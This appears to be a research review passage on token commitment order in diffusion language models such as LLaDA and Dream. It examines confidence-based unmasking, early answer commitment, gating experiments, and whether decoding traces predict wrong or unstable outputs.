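| LLaDA: solutions compared | 40 | 81 | 182 | 813 |

With 32 digits hidden, for example, Dream got the answer wrong 21.1% of the time when the hidden digits were easy to predict and 51.0% of the time when they were not.

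The comparison includes only solutions for which the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The choice of digits made no difference in the others. If those count as zero, the average effect over all 2,000 solutions ranges from about 1 to 23 points for Dream and from 0.6 to 12 points for LLaDA. So uncertain context matters a great deal when much of the calculation is missing, but hardly at all when four digits are missing.

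He and colleagues also didn't control for the model's confidence in the answer. That confidence may have fallen along with the certainty of the earlier digits, in which case a confidence rule would already have delayed the answer. The experiment shows that uncertain context is associated with wrong answers, but not that confidence fails to reflect that uncertainty.

Their second analysis does compare predictions of similar confidence. Dream has 28 layers and LLaDA has 32, and applying the model's output stage to the hidden states of an earlier layer shows which token ranks highest at that point. He and colleagues counted how many consecutive layers, up to the last, had the same top token. Among Dream's predictions with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, 26.5% of those that had held for at least two layers were wrong, compared with 4.6% of those that had held for at least ten. The first group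 includes the second, so the error rate for predictions that had held for only two to nine layers must be higher than 26.5%.

Predictions were also more likely to be wrong if their probability had peaked in an earlier layer and fallen by the last one. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.9 that had stayed the same for five to eight layers, the error rate was 4.6% when the probability had fallen a little from its peak and 23.7% when it had fallen a lot. Two tokens with the same confidence can therefore have error rates that differ several-fold. Output probabilities alone can't distinguish them, but the sampler could record each layer's prediction and probability without another forward pass. In He and colleagues' tests, a sampler that used this information took only 3% longer than Fast-dLLM.

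### Is confidence above 0.9 safe?

Defenders of confidence can point to the same data, in which predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were almost never wrong, whether they had stayed the same for two layers or ten. When He and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K with blocks and their layer test, 81% of all positions were committed because their confidence had reached 0.9. On this view, confidence is unreliable in the middle of its range but reliable at the top, where most tokens are committed.

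But filling in hidden digits in a correct solution is much easier than writing the solution. Most of the solution is visible, and every visible token is right. During generation, the model starts with the whole response masked and builds on its own mistakes. The experiment also fixes the position and length of the answer, so the model can't end the text too early or leave too little room. These conditions resemble the last part of a successful generation, when only a few gaps remain. The results have little bearing on the first steps, which an overseer most wants to interpret.

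The 0.9 threshold offered much less protection in real generation. Using it without blocks lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 20 points for LLaDA and more than 45 for Dream, partly because the models committed end-of-text tokens early. Order also matters for ordinary tokens. In another test by He and colleagues, unmasking the answer last raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%, and also unmasking each calculation's operands before its result raised it to 72.0%.

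*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) gives a case where we can say exactly what a confident prediction overlooks. In the sum 4562 + 1438, the last column adds up to 10 and produces a carry. The next two columns each add up to 9 and pass the carry along, so the first digit of the result is 6. Someone who looked only at the first few columns would see 4 + 1 and write 5. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance that the nearest $w$ columns all do is $10^{-w}$. A network that uses only three columns would therefore be unable to determine the carry in one case in a thousand. It could be almost certain of its digits and well calibrated on ordinary sums, yet have no basis for its guess when the chain of nines is long.

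LLaDA's base model was given 200 additions with chains of 28 such columns. It got 8.5% of them wrong when the sampler filled the most confident digit first, and none wrong when the sampler filled the digits from right to left, as people do on paper. In some of the errors, the model had committed a digit at the top of a chain with high confidence while digits further down were still masked, and that digit was off by one. The prompt contained both numbers in full, but the model lacked the intermediate digits, from which it could have worked out the carry one column at a time.

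Training can make this worse. Kim and No also trained small networks on 32-digit additions, one with ordinary random masking and one on the partly filled answers that a confidence rule tends to produce. The second network committed the digit at the top of a chain before any digit within it in 32.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the first. In all 751 of these early commitments, it used the carry that the top column's own digits suggested. The committed digit was right in the 441 cases where that carry was correct and wrong in the other 310.

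## Do harder tokens commit later?

On some arithmetic problems, the confidence rule delays difficult answers, occasionally for most of the generation. The best evidence comes from ReasonOrderQA, a benchmark that Yu, Fu and colleagues introduced in *Thinking Out of Order* (2026).

### The ReasonOrderQA experiment

Each of the 1,000 problems contains a passage of about 1,000 tokens, mostly filler, with a few sentences such as "The secret key X is 42" scattered through it. The model has to find the keys and put them into a formula that sets the problem's difficulty level. The prompt asks for the answer first, then the reasoning, then a list of the keys. This order is awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because it has to state the result before writing out any working.

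Yu and colleagues ran LLaDA on a canvas of 256 positions for 256 steps, at temperature zero and without dividing the canvas into smaller blocks. They recorded the step at which the model unmasked the last token of the answer, first with the confidence rule and then with the same network forced to fill positions from left to right.

| Level | Formula | Share of problems | Answer complete, left to right | Answer complete, confidence rule | Correct, confidence rule |
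| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X + Y + Z | 24% | step 10.0 | step 10.1 | 99% |
| 2 | X + Y − Z | 39% | step 10.1 | step 12.8 | about 55% |
| 3 | (X + Y) × Z | 26% | step 11.9 | step 63.1 | about 35% |
| 4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 11% | step 13.4 | step 203.1 | about 1% |

The model committed the answer 193 steps later at the hardest level than at the easiest under the confidence rule, and 3.4 steps later under left-to-right. Its average confidence in the answer tokens fell from about 0.99 at the easiest level to about 0.55 at the hardest.

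The comparison is unusually clean because only the rule changes, not the network or the problems. Difficulty is based on the formula and the size of the numbers, which the ranking doesn't use. An appendix does define a token's difficulty as the number of steps it takes to reach a confidence such as 0.9, but the four levels don't depend on that definition. The answer sits directly after the prompt, where the sampler normally fills positions early, but at levels 3 and 4 the confidence rule left those positions masked. The confidence rule therefore passes the uncertainty check here, and the left-to-right rule fails it.

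Some of the delay may come from the length of the answer, though. The keys go up to 20 at level 1, 50 at level 2 and 100 at levels 3 and 4, so answers have at most two digits at the first two levels, five at level 3 and six at level 4. The recorded step belongs to the last answer token, so one late digit delays the whole answer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one. If tokens were committed in random order on this canvas, a one-token answer would be complete at step 128.5 on average and a five-token answer at step 214, even if both were equally difficult. The left-to-right run can't rule this out, because each extra token adds exactly one step under that rule. A better control would be an easy question with a long answer, such as copying a six-digit number from the passage.

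The result also depends on running without blocks. In the left-to-right runs, the answer typically ended between positions 10 and 14. With blocks of 32, the answer would fall inside the first block, so the sampler would have to complete it by step 32 however hard the formula was.

### Accuracy under the different rules

Yu and colleagues argue that the delay lets the reasoning settle before the sampler commits the answer, and that this protects LLaDA when the prompt asks for the answer first. They tested five rules with both prompt orders and compared them with the autoregressive Qwen 2.5.

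| Accuracy on ReasonOrderQA (%) | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, margin | 74.7 | 60.0 | 19.7 |
| LLaDA, confidence | 69.0 | 57.3 | 17.0 |
| LLaDA, entropy | 60.4 | 54.5 | 9.8 |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 15.0 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.8 | 29.4 | 68.0 |

The random-order row is a problem for the explanation. Random order doesn't take difficulty into account, yet it lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the confidence and margin rules did. The confidence rule beat random order by 6 points when the answer came first and by 9 when the reasoning came first, so ranking by confidence helps with both prompts. Random order may do well because it also completes most multi-token answers late, when much of the other text is visible. Even the left-to-right version of LLaDA stayed well ahead of Qwen when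 the answer came first.

On GSM8K, LLaDA reached about 55% with either prompt, while Qwen managed about 23% with the answer first. But 55% is low for LLaDA, and close to the 52.8% that Yeom and colleagues measured when end-of-text tokens displaced nearly all the reasoning. The prompt order may therefore have mattered little partly because there was little reasoning to order. Dream lost nearly half its accuracy on GSM8K when the answer came first, a drop that Yu and colleagues attribute to the model's autoregressive origins.

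The timing of the key list raises another doubt. Yu and colleagues tracked the network's predictions for the whole canvas at every step, including positions that were still masked, and noted when the predicted list of keys became almost entirely correct. This took 87 steps at level 1 and 49 at level 2. The sampler had already committed the answers by then, at steps 10 and 13 on average, and nearly all the level 1 answers were right. The numbers were in the prompt, so the network could add them without listing them first. The list clearly came before the answer only at level 4, at step 20 against step 203. At level 3 both arrived at about step 63.

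### Where the pattern weakens

Yu and colleagues found that delaying the answer helped only when the answer was clearly harder than the text around it. By their account, finding the keys and combining them are about equally hard at level 2, so confidence is a poor guide to which should come first. Accuracy at that level reached about 55% by step 20 and barely changed afterwards. At level 3, accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end, which is the best sign in their data that waiting improves an answer.

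Longer canvases made this worse. With 64 positions, the predicted key list was almost correct within 4 to 11 steps at every level. With 256 positions, it took 49 to 87 steps at the first three levels, two to three times as long even after adjusting for the larger canvas. Accuracy was also lower and stopped improving sooner. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model is worse at telling easy positions from hard ones when it has to predict more of them at once.

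At level 4, LLaDA got one of 109 answers right, so the average of 203 steps mostly reflects long delays before it committed a wrong number. The confidence rule had to fill the answer positions eventually, whether or not the network had found a solution.

Within a level, later answers were also more often wrong. At level 3, correct answers were complete at about step 30 on average. Wrong answers must have averaged roughly step 80, since the average for all answers was 63 and about a third were correct. The one correct answer at level 4 also came earlier than most of the wrong ones.

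The same tendency is much weaker on ordinary maths problems. On MATH-500, which has five official difficulty levels, answers were complete on average at steps 49, 49, 68, 73 and 72, from the easiest level to the hardest. Average confidence in the answer tokens fell only from 0.59 to 0.56. An overseer who saw an answer completed at step 70 could infer very little about the question's level.

### Names, function words and punctuation

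Difficulty also varies between kinds of word. In *What Gets Unmasked First?*, Wang, Devasier and Li (2026) gave models short lists of facts, such as an aerodrome's name and elevation, and asked for a sentence expressing them. They logged when each token became visible, on a scale from 0 (first step) to 1 (last step). As a control they used LLaMA 3.3, an autoregressive model, whose timings show where each kind of word tends to appear in a sentence.

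| Average point of commitment | LLaMA 3.3 | LLaDA | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, dates and numbers | 0.474 | 0.385 | 0.423 |
| Function words | 0.501 | 0.576 | 0.613 |
| Words for relations, mostly verbs | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.655 |
| Punctuation | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.616 |

Both diffusion models commit names early and the words that connect them later. LLaDA commits punctuation last, but punctuation comes nearly as late in LLaMA because full stops end sentences. Position therefore explains most of the lateness, and low confidence need not be a cause.

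Wang and colleagues call this order content-first and compare it to a person deciding what to mention before composing a sentence. A simpler explanation is that the names are already in the prompt and the model only has to copy them. "Bedford Aerodrome" is a rare phrase, but it is easy to predict from a prompt that contains it. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that context matters more than the word itself. In LLaDA and Dream, rare tokens are harder to predict than common ones on average, but even rare tokens become fairly easy once most of the text is visible.

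Training can change the order even when the task stays the same. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on sentences of this kind, the first full stop's average position in the order fell from 0.720 to 0.385, and the share of content tokens committed before it fell from 60.9% to 17.8%. This often fixed the sentence's length too soon, so the model left facts out or padded the text. They then multiplied the confidence of full stops and end markers by 0.25 before ranking, which moved the first full stop back to 0.607 and raised the share of content tokens committed before it to 89.9%. The timing of a full stop in such a trace could therefore reflect the training data or a single multiplier.

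Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar order using a different measure, the step after which the network's prediction for a position stopped changing. This need not be the step at which the sampler filled the position. Lu hid 40% of the tokens in passages of 10 to 25 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had LLaDA's base model restore them over 32 steps. Numbers settled first, at step 3.37 on average, followed by nouns at 4.07, verbs at 4.46, function words at 4.92 and punctuation at 4.97.

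The order was much the same in three runs, but the gap between first and last was only 1.6 steps out of 32. The model also started with most of each sentence, so the task was closer to filling gaps than to writing from scratch. Predictions that settled later were not right more often. In the run that Lu examined in detail, 62% of predictions that settled immediately were right, compared with 31% of those that settled between steps 5 and 9 and 49% of those that settled after step 9.

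### The flexibility trap

Function words include connectives such as "therefore" and "since", which matter more to an argument than most function words. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that connectives dominated the tokens that LLaDA's confidence rule most often passed over on MATH-500. Earlier research on autoregressive models calls such words forks because the argument can go in several directions after them.

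Suppose a solution begins "The two triangles share an angle" and the next word is still masked. If all the later text is masked too, "therefore", "suppose" and "however" may all be plausible, and each leads to a different next step. If the sampler has already filled in "their sides are proportional" further along, the model only has to choose a word that joins the two statements.

Ni and colleagues found that when LLaDA wrote from left to right, its entropy was generally high on reaching a connective. Under the confidence rule, entropy at connectives had dropped sharply by the time the sampler filled them, although the average entropy over all tokens was about the same in both orders. Ni and colleagues call this entropy degradation and found it across a list of 26 connectives.

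*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) proves the effect for a simplified case. Suppose a fork has entropy $H_0$ when none of the easier tokens around it are visible, and each easier token $a$ lowers that entropy by a fixed amount $\eta_a$ once it is filled. If $R$ is the set of easier tokens filled before the fork, the expected entropy at the fork is

$$\bar H=H_0-\sum_{a\in R}\eta_a .$$

Suppose a fork has 1.5 nats of entropy, and three easier tokens, one to its left and two to its right, each lower that entropy by 0.4 nats once filled. A left-to-right sampler fills only the left token before it reaches the fork, so 1.1 nats remain. The confidence rule fills all three first, which leaves 0.3 nats.

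Ni and colleagues argue that this narrows the range of solutions the model can reach. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, at a temperature of 0.6 and with blocks of 32 tokens for the confidence rule.

| LLaDA on HumanEval (%) | One attempt | 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 40.5 | 67.1 |
| Random | 12.4 | 64.9 |
| Left to right | 34.5 | 83.0 |

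The confidence rule was better for a single attempt, but its attempts were too similar to one another. With 1,024 attempts, left-to-right decoding solved 21.3% of all the problems that the confidence rule never solved, while the confidence rule solved only 0.6% that left-to-right decoding never solved. Larger blocks, which give the sampler more freedom, steadily lowered Pass@k. *The Flexibility Trap* makes an exception for puzzles such as Sudoku, where free ordering clearly helps.

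Jeon and colleagues dispute the cause of the lost variety. They blame the way LLaDA's rule discards most of the unlikely tokens it draws. When they chose the most confident position before drawing its token, Pass@k was about as good as with left-to-right decoding. Their rule still postpones uncertain positions, so postponement can't be the main reason for the loss. Their explanation seems right, but it doesn't contradict the entropy measurements. A connective can still be fitted in afterwards even when repeated attempts differ.

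In *Fork-dLLM*, Frković, Jazbec and Naesseth (2026) give further evidence against a necessary trade-off. They found that Fast-dLLM also came close to left-to-right Pass@k once they tuned its threshold and temperature together. On HumanEval, fallback steps, where no position passes the threshold, supplied about an eighth of LLaDA's tokens but nearly half of the total entropy. Their own sampler fills the leftmost masked position at these steps. On MATH-500, the tokens it committed there were mostly words like "Since", "First" and "Thus", while words like "dollars" and "hours" tended to pass the threshold. An overseer could therefore find many of the forks from a log that marks fallback steps, without extra computation.

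When the confidence rule unmasks "therefore" late, the conclusion may well already be in place, and the word only connects it to the premise. A late "therefore" is thus not a reliable sign that the model weighed the inference before drawing it. By contrast, a late number on ReasonOrderQA usually meant that the calculation was hard, but at the hardest level the number was also almost always wrong.

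LLaDA's predictions depend only on the visible tokens, so delaying a position can improve its prediction only through the tokens the sampler fills in meanwhile. An overseer who finds a late answer should therefore check which tokens the sampler committed during the wait. The delay may have helped if they were intermediate results of the calculation, but if they were mostly end-of-text tokens and punctuation, the network had little more information at step 200 than at step 10.

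## Does an early answer mean that the model had settled it?

On ReasonOrderQA, the confidence rule delayed hard answers. But on competition maths, it often makes LLaDA fix the final number while most of the solution above it is still masked. The network may have worked out the answer before writing the explanation, or the sampler may have committed to a guess that the rest of the text then had to fit.

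Yeom and colleagues define the pattern by comparing two medians. With commitment steps scaled to run from 0 to 1, $t^*$ is the median step of the answer's tokens and $\tau$ is the median step of the reasoning printed before it. A response is answer-first if

$$g=t^*-\tau<0 .$$

They also measure backfill, the share of reasoning positions committed after the answer. Suppose a model commits five reasoning tokens at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the answer at 0.3. Then $g=0.3-0.5=-0.2$, so the response is answer-first. Its backfill is 60%, because three of the five reasoning tokens come after the answer.

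### Restricting where the sampler can commit

Yeom and colleagues ran the confidence rule under three policies that differ only in which positions can be filled. Unrestricted decoding can fill any masked position. Frontier gating can fill only the leftmost mask and the 15 positions after it, so the window moves as the text fills in. The block policy uses blocks of 32 positions.

On MATH-500 with a canvas of 512 positions, 73.9% of LLaDA's unrestricted responses were answer-first. The answer typically became permanent 23% of the way through decoding, and the reasoning 50%. Gating delayed the answer to 96%, eliminated answer-first responses and raised accuracy from 27.5% to 35.6%. Longer delays did not keep improving accuracy, which stayed much the same, and always above the unrestricted figure, as varying the window from 1 to 128 positions changed the answer's timing.

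The effect depends heavily on how much room the model has. In the table, LLaDA-1.5 is a later version of LLaDA with extra training on preferences. The gain is the accuracy with gating minus the accuracy without it.

| MATH-500, by canvas length | 256 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA: backfill | 80% | 77% | 46% | 2% |
| LLaDA: gain (points) | 9.3 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5: backfill | 84% | 80% | – | 6% |
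| LLaDA-1.5: gain (points) | 13.0 | 6.9 | – | 4.9 |
| Dream: backfill | 2% | 2% | – | 1% |
| Dream: gain (points) | 3.2 | 2.4 | – | 5.3 |

On the two shorter canvases, LLaDA commits the answer early and then keeps writing until the canvas is full. With 1,024 positions, the typical response has only 2% backfill, but responses vary widely. In 42.7% of them, LLaDA still wrote at least a tenth of its reasoning after the answer.

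Dream has almost no backfill on any canvas, yet gating helped it a little. Part of that gain comes from 54 unrestricted responses that filled the longest canvas and were all wrong. Without them, the gain at 1,024 positions falls to 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero. Backfill therefore explains the LLaDA results much better than the Dream ones.

*HiLo-RD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a short canvas makes the answer appear earlier, using 155 cases that LLaDA got wrong with 512 positions but right with 1,024. Just before the first commitment near the end of the short canvas, the network's attention (the weights that determine how much each position draws on others) was concentrated near that end. Adding 512 masked positions to the same half-written text made attention less concentrated there.

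Once the tail was committed, the unfinished positions near the front increased their attention to it by 1.9 percentage points immediately and by 4.2 after 32 more steps, while their attention to the reasoning already written fell by 1.9. The early answer thus becomes input to the reasoning that is supposed to support it.

Attention weights alone don't prove influence, so Li, Yu and colleagues also intervened. They kept the tail positions masked for the first tenth of the remaining steps, and LLaDA then got 43.2% of the 155 cases right. A control that instead blocked whichever position ranked highest at those steps corrected 30.3%. The difference supports the explanation, but the control also suggests that nearly a third of these wrong answers depended on details of the unmasking order that had no special connection to the tail. All 155 answers were originally wrong, so the experiment can't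 show how many right answers a delay would make wrong.

### "Let's think step by step"

Yeom and colleagues tested LLaDA on 1,069 GSM8K questions with two prompts. One only fixed the wording of the last line, and the other also told the model to think step by step. The extra instruction raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5%, so a developer who adds it to get reasoning before the answer may get more answer-first responses instead.

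The instruction also lowered unrestricted accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%, while accuracy with gating barely changed (82.5% and 83.2%). On MATH-500, however, the instruction did not clearly change how much gating helped any of the three models.

Gating helped most where the unrestricted sampler had committed to the answer first. Under the format-only prompt, gating corrected 59.5% of that sampler's answer-first errors and 16.4% of its other errors. The association is strong, but nobody assigned questions to the answer-first group, so those questions may differ in other ways. For example, their solutions may be easy for LLaDA to complete once it writes them in order.

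### Delaying one token

To test the answer's timing directly, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems with four numerical options. The canvas started with a fixed "Reasoning:" label, 280 masked positions, a fixed "Final answer:" label and a single masked position for the letter A, B, C or D. They then ran each question in three ways:

1. The sampler ran freely, and they recorded when it committed every token.
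2. They withheld the answer position until step 140, about halfway through.
3. They withheld a reasoning position until step 140 instead, choosing the one whose commitment time in the free run was closest to the answer's.

The third run is the control. Blocking any early position changes what the sampler does next, and this alone might improve accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
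| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 86.7 | 87.5 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning token delayed | 87.5 | 88.4 | 55.8 |
| Answer delayed | 90.0 | 90.6 | 69.7 |
| Answer delay minus control (points) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 13.9 |

On all three models, the control of delaying the reasoning token displaced more of the sampler's later choices than delaying the answer did, so it was not a weaker disturbance. Dream's gain was much larger partly because it had more errors to correct. Compared with the free run, delaying the answer removed about a quarter of the errors for each LLaDA model and a third for Dream.

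The same experiment tests whether the early answers were settled. LLaDA normally committed the letter after 2% of the steps, around step 6, when at most a handful of reasoning tokens were visible. Yet 86.7% of those letters were right, whereas always choosing the most common letter would have scored 26.7%. When LLaDA had to wait until step 140 to commit the letter, it chose a different one on only 7.2% of questions, so its early answers were not blind guesses. Dream changed its letter on 24.7% of questions, and those changes turned a wrong answer into a right one five times as often as the reverse.

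The setting is artificial in ways that favour early answers. The wrong options came from other questions, so the network could perhaps reject some of them without solving the problem. The fixed labels also put visible text next to the answer position, and the sampler tends to fill such positions first. In ordinary MATH-500 responses, LLaDA's answer came at 23% and Dream's at 42%, compared with 2% and 0.7% here. Yeom and colleagues also point out that the control matches the timing of the answer token but not its influence on the rest of the text, so delaying some other influential token might help just as much.

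The method is more useful to an overseer than the exact gains. The overseer can run a prompt again with the answer position withheld, which takes one more generation. If the answer changes, the first one depended on being fixed early. The check needs an answer that occupies known positions. A Python function has no such separate answer, and frontier gating brought no measurable benefit on HumanEval or MBPP.

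### Results committed before their operands

Intermediate results, like the final answer, can be unmasked too early. In the ordering test by He and colleagues, holding back the answer until last added 5.3 points of accuracy, and requiring operands to precede their results added another 9.7. They don't report the model or the number of problems behind these figures, so the exact gains are somewhat uncertain.

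If the pattern holds more widely, most of the damage from early commitment happens inside the reasoning, and an overseer who tracks only when the final answer is fixed would miss it. In one of the paper's examples, the sampler fixed a total of $1330 early, whereas delaying it gave the correct $1430. The total depended on an insurance amount that may still have been masked when the sampler filled in the total.

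A model may also commit a result and its operands at the same step without anything being wrong. He et al. found that one forward pass could produce all the digits of 1430, and even the whole calculation 1300 + 130 = 1430. A result is suspicious when the model commits it while its operands are still masked and uncertain.

### A fixed token and a settled prediction

A commitment log records when a token became permanent, which can be long after the network first predicted it. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026), which studies models that also take images, defines $T_{\text{commit}}$ as the step at which the answer becomes permanent, and $T_{\text{stab}}$ as the first step from which the network's top prediction matches the final answer for the rest of the log.

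Suppose the top prediction at a masked answer position goes as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top prediction | 18 | 24 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 24, committed |

Here $T_{\text{stab}}$ is 4 and $T_{\text{commit}}$ is 6. If the sampler had committed 24 at step 2, both would be 2, and the return to 18 would never have appeared. An early commitment therefore removes the evidence that could show it was premature. Only predictions logged while a position is still masked are useful here, because later ones may be copied from the canvas.

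In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at the LLaDA runs on GSM8K whose final output contained the right answer, and recorded when that answer first became the top prediction.

| Right answer already predicted | By 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence rule, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Confidence rule, blocks of 32, with "Answer:" added | 59.7% | 75.8% |
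| Random rule, no blocks | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The headline figure of 97% comes from the random rule. Under the confidence rule, which most people use, fewer than a quarter of the answers had appeared by the halfway point. The two runs also used different block lengths, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of rule alone.

In the middle row, where the text "Answer:" was added, the share found in the first quarter of the run rose from 7.9% to 59.7%. The label marks where the number will go but gives no information about the sum. Without the label, the network has to predict both the number and its exact position, which depends on how long the reasoning turns out to be. The network may therefore often have computed the number before it could predict where to put it.

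These percentages cover only runs that ended with the right answer, and an answer that appears early may later change. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLaDA predicted the right answer and then changed it. On GSM8K, with 128 positions and 64 steps, its final answer was right on 68.5% of questions, but its prediction was right at some step on 80.5%. It had therefore predicted the right answer at least once on 38% of the questions it finally got wrong. In one example, it predicted the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but had changed it to 2 by step 64.

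Wang, Fang and colleagues describe these answers as overwritten, but the positions were still masked, and only the network's predictions for them changed. Some of the lost answers were probably correct by luck, since each question had 64 chances to be answered correctly. A weighted vote over the predictions from all steps improved accuracy by only 1.5% on average, so the right answer was hard to pick out.

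A prediction can also settle early and be wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues built a sampler called Prophet, which fills every remaining mask at once when the top token in the answer region leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. On GSM8K it stopped LLaDA after about 160 of 256 steps with no loss of accuracy, so the later steps rarely improved the answer. Across twelve benchmarks, LLaDA's largest speedup was on Countdown, where Prophet ran 2.67 times faster than full decoding. LLaDA solved 15.3% of those puzzles with either method, so most of the answers that settled early enough for Prophet to stop were wrong.

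### Inside the network

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, looked below the level of predicted tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, many of which a person can recognise, such as a mention of the Internet of Things. For each position, they compared the set $A$ of strongest features at one step with the set $B$ at the next:

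$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If each set has five features and the sets share four, $J$ is 4/6, or 0.67. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tracked $J$ for positions before and after the sampler filled them. They ran Dream on 800 GSM8K questions, unmasking one token per step, under the random, margin and entropy rules.

Under the margin and entropy rules, the features at masked positions changed a lot in the early steps and then settled quickly. In the deeper layers, they kept changing after the token was fixed. The network therefore continues to process a committed token using later context. It might come to represent a committed answer differently as the reasoning fills in, although LLaDA's and Dream's samplers do not let it replace the token.

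Stable features don't guarantee a good answer. Features changed least under the random rule, but the model solved 8% of the questions with that rule, compared with 56% with margin and 59% with entropy. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that early change followed by settling may be associated with higher accuracy, but this is a conjecture based on three unmasking orders in one model. The measurements also average over all positions, so they don't show when the answer itself settled.

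How settled a position looks also depends on what one measures. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues tracked only the strongest feature, it was largely stable before and after unmasking under all three rules. Lu found that, throughout generation, simple classifiers could read coarse linguistic labels from LLaDA's internal states more easily than the exact word. Coarse labels are easier to read anyway because they have fewer possible values, but the network could well have determined that a position would hold a number before determining which one.

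### Why the hardest ReasonOrderQA answers came late

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, LLaDA completed the hardest answers late, at step 203 of 256 on average. The kind of answer explains much of the difference. Both tests put the answer in a known place beside visible text, but the multiple-choice test needed only a single letter, which LLaDA could usually predict almost at once, so the unmasking rule committed it early. Yu and colleagues' test needed a number of up to six digits, for which LLaDA's average confidence was about 0.55, so the same rule left it until late.

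On MATH-500 the two sets of results agree quite well. Yu and colleagues report average answer times of 49 to 73 steps in a 256-step run, which is 19% to 28% of the way through. This is close to the 23% that Yeom and colleagues measured on a canvas twice as long. The very late answers occur only with the hardest formulas in ReasonOrderQA.

Yeom and colleagues also found that harder problems were more often answer-first. The share rose from 36.4% at the easiest MATH level to 92.2% at the hardest, and from 4.5% to 41.1% on GSM8K as the number of solution steps increased. Hard answers can still be committed later, because the label depends on the share of the reasoning committed before the answer, not on the step at which the answer is committed. Suppose the sampler commits one token per step and fixes the answer at step 120, after 110 reasoning tokens. If the full solution has 200 reasoning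 tokens, more than half came before the answer, so the response isn't answer-first. If it has 400, fewer than half did, so the response is answer-first even though the answer was committed at the same step.

The answer times fit this account. On GSM8K, answers to harder questions came slightly later (correlation 0.14), but the link disappeared once Yeom and colleagues controlled for the timing of the reasoning. On MATH-500, they found no significant link.

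Canvas length also had opposite effects in the two studies. Yu and colleagues got lower accuracy with 256 positions than with 64, while LLaDA's unrestricted accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 27.5% to 34.8% when the canvas grew from 512 to 1,024. A ReasonOrderQA solution fits in 64 positions, so a longer canvas mostly gives the network more blanks to predict. A competition problem can need several hundred tokens of working, and a longer canvas lets LLaDA write more of it before filling in the answer.

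## Can the trace predict wrong or unstable outputs?

A full decision trace contains the step at which an answer becomes permanent, the probability of every token at commitment and, if the developer stores the proposals that the sampler discards, a rough draft of the whole text at every step. An overseer could use any of these to look for outputs that are wrong or unstable. An output is unstable if another run with the same prompt would give a different answer.

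### Commitment times and repeated runs

*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) tested whether the timing within one run predicts disagreement between runs. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream, and ran each model 20 times on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, for 32,000 generations in total. The benchmarks were GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and a set of true-or-false logical expressions.

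Let time run from 0 at the start of a generation to 1 at the end. The convergence curve $S(t)$ is the share of the scored output that has already reached its final tokens at time $t$. If the sampler never changes a committed token, the area under the curve depends only on the times $\tau_i$ at which the $n$ scored positions are committed:

$$C=\int_0^1 S(t)\,dt=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i .$$

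Suppose the sampler commits a four-token answer at times 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The average time is 0.45, so the area is 0.55. The calculation uses no probabilities, so it is a fairly pure test of what commitment times alone can predict.

For each question, Amador Díaz López averaged the area over the 20 runs and compared it with the entropy of the 20 final answers. After adjusting for model and benchmark, an area larger by 1 (its whole possible range) was associated with an entropy lower by 0.222 nats. This effect is small, since changing one of 20 identical answers raises the entropy from zero to 0.20 nats. One reason the effect is small is that all 20 runs agreed on 84% of the questions, which left little disagreement to predict.

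The link is also lopsided:

| Number of questions | Most common answer in at least 90% of runs | In fewer than 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area of at least 0.9 | 418 | 1 |
| Area below 0.9 | 1,013 | 168 |

The other runs almost always agreed with an answer that settled early, but they also agreed on 86% of the questions where the answer settled late, so late settling is a poor predictor of instability.

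Amador Díaz López then trained a classifier to predict, from the height of the curve at four points in a single run, whether the other 19 runs would produce more than one answer. Its ranking score (AUROC) was 0.854, compared with 0.753 for a classifier that received only the names of the model and the benchmark. The difference may overstate what the curve reveals about a particular question. Typical curve areas vary widely between models and benchmarks, so the four heights can partly indicate which model and benchmark they came from. Comparing the final answers of five runs scored 0.891, and adding the curves raised that by 0.04. Timing from one run is therefore a partial substitute for repeated sampling that takes less compute, and it is still useful when repeated samples are available.

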